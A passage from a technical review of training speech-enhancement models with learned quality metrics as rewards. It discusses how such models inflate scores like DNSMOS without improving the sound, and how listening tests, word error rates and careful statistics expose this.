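Here $R_j$ is the reward of output $j$, while $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

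Suppose a model produces four versions of the cafeteria clip and the reward is the sum of DNSMOS, UTMOS and the share of words a speech recognizer gets right.

| Output | DNSMOS | UTMOS | Words right | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with DNSMOS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 7.6 | +1.26 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 7.4 | +0.63 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 7.0 | −0.63 | 0 |
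| 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 6.8 | −1.26 | +1.60 |

The mean reward is 7.2 and the standard deviation is 0.316, so the first output's normalized reward is (7.6 − 7.2)/0.316 = 1.26. The fourth output has the highest DNSMOS even though it has lost half the words. Training on the sum makes this output less likely, whereas training on DNSMOS alone would do the opposite.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 7.24, 7.22, 7.18 and 7.16 would give the same four advantages, although such small differences in a predicted rating mean very little for a single clip.

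The update then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. With $\epsilon=0.2$, making a good output more than 20% likelier earns nothing extra, so no single batch can change the model very much. GRPO computes $\rho$ separately for each step of generation. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) computes it for the whole output, which makes training more stable.

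### DNSMOS with and without other scores

In *FLOWSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into clean speech in about ten steps, guided by the noisy recording. These steps are normally deterministic, so *FLOWSE-GRPO* adds randomness to two early steps during training to produce ten different outputs per recording.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded DNSMOS alone, it rose from about 3.36 to 3.59 within roughly 1,500 updates, an increase they call implausible and regard as reward hacking. Speaker similarity rose from 88.9% to 91.2% when rewarded alone, and SpeechBERTScore rose from 86.4% to 87.2% when rewarded alone, but DNSMOS fell in both cases.

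Their combined reward is

$$R=0.6\,\frac{R_{\text{DNSMOS}}}{s_{\text{DNSMOS}}}+\frac{R_{\text{speaker}}}{s_{\text{speaker}}}+\frac{R_{\text{content}}}{s_{\text{content}}}$$

where $R_{\text{content}}$ is SpeechBERTScore and each $s$ is the standard deviation of that score over a sample of outputs. Without this division, the score that varies most would dominate the sum. Wang and colleagues tried weights of 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for DNSMOS. Training concentrated too much on DNSMOS when the weight was too large and improved it too little when the weight was too small.

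| Test recordings | DNSMOS OVRL before → after | Speaker similarity | SpeechBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reverberation | 3.37 → 3.55 | 88.9 → 90.4% | 86.4 → 86.7% |
| With reverberation | 3.25 → 3.53 | 73.7 → 77.8% | 73.6 → 75.9% |
| Real | 3.12 → 3.36 | – | – |

All three scores improved, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that combining them reduces reward hacking. But on the recordings without reverberation, the combined reward raised DNSMOS to 3.55, only 0.04 below the value they call implausible and about four fifths of the gain from rewarding DNSMOS alone. Rewarding the other two scores may have kept the voice and the words intact while the model still learned much of whatever had inflated DNSMOS. Only a listening test could show whether this happened, and they do not report one.

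### Listeners compare five versions of one model

*Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, from June 2026, does include the necessary listening test. It applies GSPO to GenSE and to UniSE, another language model for enhancement, with four outputs per recording and the reward

$$R=\text{DNSMOS}+(1-\text{WER})+\text{UTMOS}$$

WER is the word error rate of the speech recognizer Whisper, so $1-\text{WER}$ measures word accuracy. The three terms have equal weights but different ranges. Going from every word wrong to every word right adds only one point, while DNSMOS and UTMOS are on five-point scales.

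For the listening test, the researchers tuned UniSE four times, once with the combined reward and once with each of its parts. Twenty-one people wearing headphones each judged ten randomly chosen comparisons. In each comparison, they heard the degraded recording and two of the five versions, and had to pick one of the two versions. Each row shows how often listeners picked that version over the one named at the top of the column.

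| Reward | None | DNSMOS | UTMOS | Word accuracy | Combined | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 66.7% | 48.3% | 60.0% | 28.6% | 1476 |
| DNSMOS | 33.3% | – | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 1335 |
| UTMOS | 51.7% | 100% | – | 39.0% | 42.9% | 1494 |
| Word accuracy | 40.0% | 50.0% | 61.0% | – | 47.5% | 1541 |
| Combined | 71.4% | 100% | 57.1% | 52.5% | – | 1571 |

Elo, a rating scale from chess, summarizes all the comparisons in one number per version. The combined reward won against every other version. The DNSMOS version never won against the combined or UTMOS versions, and it lost two thirds of its comparisons with the untuned model, though the paper's text gives its win rate against that model as 37%, not 33.3%. The training objective included a KL penalty, but this evidently did not stop training on DNSMOS from making the model worse.

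These percentages come from only 210 judgments, ten from each of 21 people. An even split would give each of the ten pairings 21 comparisons, but the pairings with results of 52.5% and 61.0% must have had at least 40 each, which leaves an average of about 16 for the other eight. Even 15 wins in 21, which would also give 71.4%, could be chance (p = 0.08). The results are also inconsistent. The word-accuracy version's Elo is 65 points above the starting model's, which implies a win rate of 59%, but it won only 40% of their direct comparisons.

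The ranking supports the combined reward over DNSMOS alone but gives much less reason to prefer it to word accuracy alone, since listeners split 52.5 to 47.5 between those two. Word accuracy may account for much of the benefit. Training a version on only DNSMOS and UTMOS would have tested this.

Training on UTMOS alone brought no clear benefit here, although listeners had preferred the GenSE version that Li and colleagues tuned on it. They trained for 400 updates instead of 3,000 and kept the original loss, so their model probably stayed closer to its starting point. But the base models and tuning methods also differed.

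GenSE had the largest score gains, but listeners never evaluated it. On speakerphone recordings, its overall score on a personalized variant of DNSMOS rose from 2.96 to 4.36. The paper presents this as evidence that the training generalizes, because the variant was not part of the reward. But the variant may share DNSMOS's errors, and a gain of 1.4 points on a five-point scale needs a listening test more than UniSE's smaller gains did.

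### More word errors despite a penalty for them

Including word accuracy in the reward doesn't guarantee that word accuracy improves. In *AuraSE*, Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tuned one flow-matching model by several methods with the same reward, weighted 40% for DNSMOS and 20% each for word accuracy, speaker similarity and SpeechBERTScore. DPO and GRPO both raised DNSMOS, but they also raised the word error rate from 8.8% to at least 9.4%. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in DNSMOS can outweigh a loss in word accuracy. The unanimous rule of Zhang and colleagues prevents this trade within a pair, because an output that sounds cleaner but has worse content cannot be the winner.

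The paper's own method, inference policy optimization, lowered the word error rate to 7.6% and raised DNSMOS more than the other methods did. It generates each group of outputs with eight different decoder settings, such as more or fewer steps, so the model has more varied outputs to learn from. It also makes new pairs regularly and replaces the reference model with the latest version each time. Replacing the reference limits how much the model changes in each round, but not how far it can move from the original model in total.

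Fifteen experienced listeners rated the results on 40 real recordings after being told to watch for changed words and voices. The average rating was 3.60 before tuning and 3.74 after it, each with a margin of error of 0.13, so the improvement may be due to chance. DNSMOS OVRL rose by 0.22 on the full set of real recordings that included these 40.

### When do several scores protect better than one?

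For a small change in the output, the reward changes by

$$\Delta R=\sum_k w_k\,\Delta M_k$$

where $\Delta M_k$ is the change in score $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Suppose an artifact raises DNSMOS by 0.3, lowers UTMOS by 0.4 and leaves the words intact. With equal weights the reward falls by 0.1, and the model learns to avoid the artifact. If another artifact raises DNSMOS by 0.3 and UTMOS by 0.1, the reward rises by 0.4, so the incentive to add it is stronger than with DNSMOS alone. Combining scores therefore helps when they fail in different ways, and can make matters worse when they share a blind spot.

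*Multi-Metric Optimization using Generative Adversarial Networks for Near-End Speech Intelligibility Enhancement* reports that networks trained on one intelligibility metric did worse on the others, while a network trained on three of them also did best on a fourth not used in training. In text-to-speech, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) found in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* that a KL penalty did not stop a model from exploiting a single score. When they rewarded a model for word accuracy and scores from two quality predictors, its listener ratings held steady but did not clearly improve.

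Adding another predictor of the same kind to a reward may give little protection against exploitation. Ochiai and colleagues raised the scores of four quality predictors at once without making the speech sound better. In Multi-CMGAN+/+, training on all three DNSMOS ratings moved the enhanced waveform further from the clean speech.

Unlike DNSMOS and UTMOS, word accuracy, speaker similarity and SpeechBERTScore compare the output with a transcript or a clean recording. A model can't score well on them with clean-sounding speech that has the wrong words or the wrong voice. However, training with them requires transcripts or clean recordings, which mostly limits it to artificial mixtures. These scores also miss some defects. The PESQetarian's whistling output had almost the same word error rate as the unprocessed speech, so a penalty on word errors would have done little to prevent the whistling.

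Even complementary scores can be hard to optimize together, because a change that improves one may worsen another. *MetricGAN-OKD* (2023) describes this problem as "confusing gradient directions". It trains several enhancement networks simultaneously, one for each metric, rather than mixing the metrics in one loss. Each network also learns to imitate the others. This improved several scores at once compared with earlier multi-metric methods. Imitation addresses the conflict between metrics, but if two metrics overrate the same artifact, their networks can still learn it and pass it on to each other.

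## How can one tell whether a higher score is a real improvement?

If a model gains 0.2 points on PESQ or DNSMOS, its developer can check the gain in several ways, from a few minutes of computing to a full listening test. The quick checks can reveal a false gain early, but passing them doesn't prove that the speech sounds better.

### Score recordings of known quality

A quality metric should put white noise near the bottom of its scale and clean speech near the top. Leglaive and colleagues checked this on the artificial test set of the CHiME-7 contest. The table compares the results with those of two contest entries.

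| Recording | SIG | BAK | OVRL | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 2.86 | 1.08 | 2.22 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| Unprocessed speech | 3.50 | 2.93 | 2.85 | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| N&B, the winner | 3.45 | 4.03 | 2.98 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| CMGAN-FT, trained on DNSMOS | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.53 | 1.59 | 0.64 |
| Clean speech | 3.41 | 3.67 | 2.91 | 4.64 | 1.00 |

White noise contains no speech, yet it scores 2.86 on the DNSMOS scale for speech signal quality. On the overall scale (OVRL), clean speech scores only 0.69 points higher than white noise, and CMGAN-FT scores 0.62 points higher than clean speech.

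A model that recovered the clean speech perfectly would score 2.91. The other 0.62 points therefore can't come from getting closer to the clean speech. Either CMGAN-FT improved on the clean recordings or DNSMOS overrated its output.

Some of the clean recordings contain noise that a good model could remove, because volunteers made them for audiobooks and an automatic procedure labelled them as clean. This noise explains the BAK scores fairly well, since several systems that never trained on DNSMOS also scored above clean speech. It is a poor explanation for the SIG scores, because of the eight systems that Leglaive and colleagues scored, only the two Sheffield systems trained on DNSMOS beat clean speech by more than 0.04 points on SIG, with margins of 0.38 and 0.55. Imperfect recordings also can't explain the score for white noise.

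The same check exposed a worse problem in TorchAudio-Squim, a set of networks that estimate PESQ, STOI and SI-SDR without a clean reference recording. Its PESQ estimates averaged 1.21 for white noise and 1.23 for clean speech, so they barely distinguished the two on these recordings.

The official PESQ and STOI programs pass the check easily, but passing doesn't make them safe to optimize, because the check uses only a few known signals, which cover very little of what a network can produce. For example, a single loud click can still raise PESQ.

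### Use metrics that do not contain the target

Papers on metric-trained models often report PESQ, CSIG, CBAK, COVL, STOI and a signal-to-noise ratio averaged over short segments. These six scores are not independent, because CSIG, CBAK and COVL are weighted sums that include PESQ. The components of each sum have different ranges, so the weights alone aren't enough to tell how much each component matters. De Oliveira and colleagues (2026) therefore computed each component's share of the variance, using noisy and enhanced speech from two test sets.

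| Composite score | PESQ | Next component | Spectral slope distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIG | 59.2% | log-likelihood ratio, 40.2% | 0.7% |
| CBAK | 69.0% | segmental signal-to-noise ratio, 30.3% | 0.8% |
| COVL | 91.1% | log-likelihood ratio, 8.6% | 0.4% |

A gain in COVL therefore mostly reflects the gain in PESQ. In SB-SGMSE+, the highest PESQ weight raised COVL on matched data by 0.80 points, almost exactly as much as it raised PESQ, but listeners liked that version least.

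Distill-MOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings and was not used in training, did better. It ranked the three versions of SB-SGMSE+ in the same order as listeners did, with scores of 3.90, 3.78 and 3.73 on matched data. But on mismatched data it gave a slightly higher score to the SEMamba version trained with the PESQ discriminator, which listeners liked less.

In *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a predictor agreed with listeners on which of two systems was better, or that the two were tied. They counted average scores within 0.125 points of each other as a tie. The recordings came from CHiME-7 and from the 2024 edition of URGENT, a series of contests for models that repair many kinds of distortion.

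| Predictor | Agreement, CHiME-7 | Agreement, URGENT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UniVERSA-Ext | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| SCOREQ | 65.7% | 73.6% |
| Distill-MOS | 49.4% | 73.1% |
| UTMOS | 9.4% | 72.8% |
| NISQA | 40.9% | 67.1% |
| DNSMOS | 30.8% | 52.9% |
| Average of all six | 40.8% | 79.8% |

Random guessing among the three outcomes would be right a third of the time. The CHiME-7 column gives only rough estimates because five conditions make only ten pairs, four of which include CMGAN-FT, which was trained on DNSMOS. URGENT 2024 had 23 systems, and even there the best single predictor was wrong about almost one pair in four.

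Most errors on URGENT 2024 involved ties. The predictors reversed the listeners' preference in at most 7.6% of pairs, while errors involving a tie occurred in 20.8 to 40.4%. NISQA scores differed where listeners found no difference in 20.6% of pairs, and missed a real difference in only 4.0%. A large gap in predicted scores is fairly good evidence of a real difference between systems that nobody has tuned on the predictor, but listeners often notice no difference when the gap is small.

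Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for single clips in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026*, a contest to predict listeners' judgments. The best entry's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.779 with ratings of individual enhanced clips, but the best correlation for preferences between two versions of a clip was only 0.487. Predictions matched listeners' preferences more often when those preferences were strong.

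A metric is no longer an independent check once someone optimizes a system for it. When Ochiai and colleagues adjusted the output of the URGENT 2026 baseline to raise DNSMOS alone, DNSMOS rose by 0.88 points, but other scores fell and the baseline dropped from 13th to 15th on the leaderboard. When they raised the scores from four predictors together, the baseline climbed to 6th, high enough to qualify for the contest's listening test. Using several metrics therefore protects against a model that exploits one of them, but not against one that exploits them all. Ochiai and colleagues advise organizers to keep secret which predictors they use for ranking.

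### Count the words a recognizer gets right

Speech recognizers offer a different kind of evidence, because they test whether the words survived. If the correct transcript has $N$ words, and the recognizer replaces $S$ of them, leaves out $D$ and adds $I$, the word error rate is

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Word accuracy is 1 minus this number. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found in *Too Good to Be True* that the result depends heavily on the recognizer. They had twenty people transcribe recordings from EARS-WHAM and ran several recognizers on the same audio. The table shows word accuracy for people and for two of the recognizers.

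| Recording | People | QuartzNet | Parakeet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 94.6% | 97.0% |
| Noisy | 85.6% | 58.2% | 95.0% |
| NCSN++M, trained on MSE | 81.2% | 71.2% | 89.8% |
| SEMamba | 77.7% | 72.7% | 87.2% |
| StoRM | 76.7% | 66.2% | 85.6% |
| SB-SGMSE+ | 76.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |
| SGMSE+ | 69.0% | 59.7% | 73.4% |

QuartzNet, a small speech recognizer, recognized words more accurately after enhancement by any of the five models, but people understood the unprocessed recordings best. Parakeet, another recognizer, had accuracy scores that ranked all seven conditions in the same order as the human transcribers' scores, so it is the better guide to which model preserves more words.

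The speech recognizer Parakeet is too accurate to reveal much about sound quality. It was trained on about 120,000 hours of speech and uses context to work out unclear words. Noise lowered its accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 9.5 points for people, so even perfect noise removal could raise its accuracy by only that much. A strong recognizer can also transcribe speech correctly despite artifacts that would annoy a listener. For their study of PESQ losses, de Oliveira and colleagues therefore used QuartzNet and a version of Parakeet that does not model how one word depends on another.

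A higher quality score can also come with lower word accuracy. SGMSE+ had the highest SCOREQ rating of the five models, 3.46, but people understood the fewest words in its output.

Small choices in the procedure also affect the results. Leaving punctuation in the transcripts lowered QuartzNet's accuracy by about 10 points, because QuartzNet outputs no punctuation, and changed its ranking of the enhancement models in 18.6% of resampled test sets. Whisper, another recognizer, sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. One such loop gave a word accuracy of −2061%, enough to distort an average over hundreds of clips. De Oliveira and colleagues set negative accuracies to zero and advise researchers to report the recognizer and text processing they used.

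### Change the recordings, then remove the metric loss

Testing on mismatched data takes little extra work when a second test set already exists. This test revealed a problem with SEMamba, whose PESQ gain turned into a loss on EARS-WHAM, but not with SB-SGMSE+, which kept its PESQ gain there and still sounded worse.

Another way to vary the data is to change the language. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that included Japanese recordings although the official training data had none. One entry, T13, was a generative model, meaning that it creates plausible new speech instead of only filtering the recording. Its DNSMOS was 3.17 on English and 3.07 on Japanese. A speech recognizer got 68.0% of characters right on T13's English output but only 36.8% on its Japanese output, compared with 74.5% on the unprocessed Japanese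 recordings. In heavy noise, T13 sometimes turned Japanese into something resembling English or another European language. Judged by DNSMOS alone, the model would have seemed to cope well with a new language.

To find out whether the metric loss caused a gain, developers have to retrain the same model without it. Everything else should stay the same, including the rule for choosing the final checkpoint. Comparing a new model with a published score can be misleading. SEMamba retrained without the discriminator scores 0.20 PESQ points below the published result, but the difference between it and a version retrained under the same conditions with the discriminator is only 0.07.

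Even a statistically significant difference between two versions of a model may be too small to hear. On matched data, two versions of SEMamba scored 3.91 and 3.90 on Distill-MOS, a difference that was significant with 824 clips. Training each version several times with different random starting values would also show how much the scores vary by chance, though this multiplies the computation needed.

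### When metrics and listeners rank systems differently

The URGENT contests compare many systems on the same recordings, so they show how far metric rankings can differ from listeners' rankings. These are some of the 2025 main-track ranks, out of 22 entries including the baseline and the unprocessed speech. Listeners rated only the English clips. Discriminative models estimate the clean speech directly, and hybrid models combine this with a generative method.

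| Entry | Type | PESQ | DNSMOS | Characters recognized | Listeners | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | discriminative | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| T2 | hybrid | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| T3 | hybrid | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| T5 | hybrid | 2 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| T9 | hybrid | 14 | 2 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| T13 | generative | 21 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 13 |

Neither PESQ nor DNSMOS reproduces the listeners' ranking. T5 ranked second on PESQ but tenth with listeners, and T9 ranked second on DNSMOS but eighth with listeners. The overall ranking agrees with listeners partly because their rating is one of the five groups of measures it combines.

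T13 ranked first in listener ratings and on DNSMOS, but it often changed what people had said. Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the listening test to German, Chinese and Japanese in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*. For Chinese, listeners gave T13's output an average rating of 3.33, compared with 1.84 for the unprocessed speech. However, the recognizer got only 20.1% of the characters right after processing, down from 69.3% before.

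The listeners heard each clip without the original and rated only its overall quality, so they had no way to know that the words had changed. Sach and colleagues recommend reporting such ratings together with a measure of whether the speech sounds match those of the clean recording. T13 scored 0.58 on that measure, compared with 0.73 for T1.

*Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge*, the organizers' 2025 analysis, gives a milder example. One of the leading entries ranked 11th on both DNSMOS and NISQA, third on POLQA, and seventh with listeners. The analysis warns against relying only on metrics that don't compare the output with the clean original.

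The organizers of the 2026 URGENT challenge used metrics only to choose six finalists, then had listeners rank them (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*). The finalist that listeners ranked first had been third on the public leaderboard, although the two rankings used different recordings.

### Design a listening test

Blind paired comparisons like those in the SB-SGMSE+ test work well for a small difference between two versions of a model. P.835 ratings take longer but can show whether a model improved the background but made the speech worse.

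The clips should represent the whole test set. If a developer picks the examples with the most striking improvement, even honest listeners' ratings will overstate how well the system works. De Oliveira and colleagues selected thirty clips from each test set and balanced the noise levels each listener heard. They left out VoiceBank-DEMAND clips shorter than 3 seconds and shortened the long EARS-WHAM recordings to about 6 seconds without cutting off a sentence.

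All versions of a clip should be equally loud, because people rate quiet clips lower. De Oliveira and colleagues set every clip to −23 LUFS (LUFS is a standard unit of perceived loudness for digital audio), and Leglaive and colleagues used −30 LUFS. Either level works.

Listeners also need practice. Before the CHiME-7 test, each listener rated 48 clips in which the researchers had varied the noise and the speech distortion separately. When only the noise increased, ratings of speech quality (SIG) fell too, though the speech had not changed. Some people evidently find it hard to judge the voice separately from the noise, so a small change in SIG after noise removal may not mean the voice itself changed.

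Attention checks matter most online, where nobody can see whether a participant is listening. The URGENT test included some clips of obviously very good or very bad quality, and others in which a voice interrupted to tell the listener which answer to select. After the first round, Sach and colleagues accepted 82.3% of the English listening work but only 28.9% of the Japanese. They collected eight valid ratings per clip and sent rejected clips out again.

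A listening test is also more informative if it includes a comparison where listeners should notice a difference. Without one, a finding of "no difference" may only mean that the test was too weak to detect it. Ochiai and colleagues asked listeners to rate clips from 0 to 100 and included the outputs of two contest systems. Their average ratings differed by 8.5 points (p = 0.011), so the test could detect a difference of that size.

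### How many preferences are enough?

Suppose listeners compare two versions of a model 100 times and prefer the new one 60 times. If they had no real preference, each judgment would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

$$p=2\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100}\approx 0.057$$

This p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same 60% preference rate would give a p-value of about 0.006 if it came from 120 preferences out of 200.

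The calculation assumes that all the judgments are independent. They probably aren't if ten people judge ten pairs each, because someone who dislikes a certain artifact will dislike it in every clip. In the extreme case, each person chooses the same version every time. The 60 preferences then come from 6 of the 10 people, and the p-value is 0.75.

Real listeners fall somewhere in between. If any two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 judgments carry about as much information as

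$$\frac{100}{1+(10-1)\times 0.1}\approx 53$$

independent ones. A 60% preference among 53 judgments gives a p-value of about 0.17.

A simple remedy is to average each listener's ratings and test those averages, as Ochiai and colleagues did with their eleven listeners. This does not solve the same problem for clips. Their test used only ten, all in English, and more listeners would not have made those clips more representative. The listeners preferred the system that had come last in the contest's own listening test to the one that had come first. The contest used different clips and a different rating method, so both results could be right.

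Testing many versions also makes false positives more likely. If ten independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Leglaive and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 for the CHiME-7 ratings and corrected for the number of comparisons.

A p-value above the threshold also doesn't show that two versions sound the same. To check whether their adjustments had changed the perceived quality, Ochiai and colleagues calculated how large a change their data could rule out. For the three adjusted versions, they could rule out changes of more than 1.8, 2.2 and 4.3 points on the 100-point scale. Even the largest is only about half the difference between the two contest systems.
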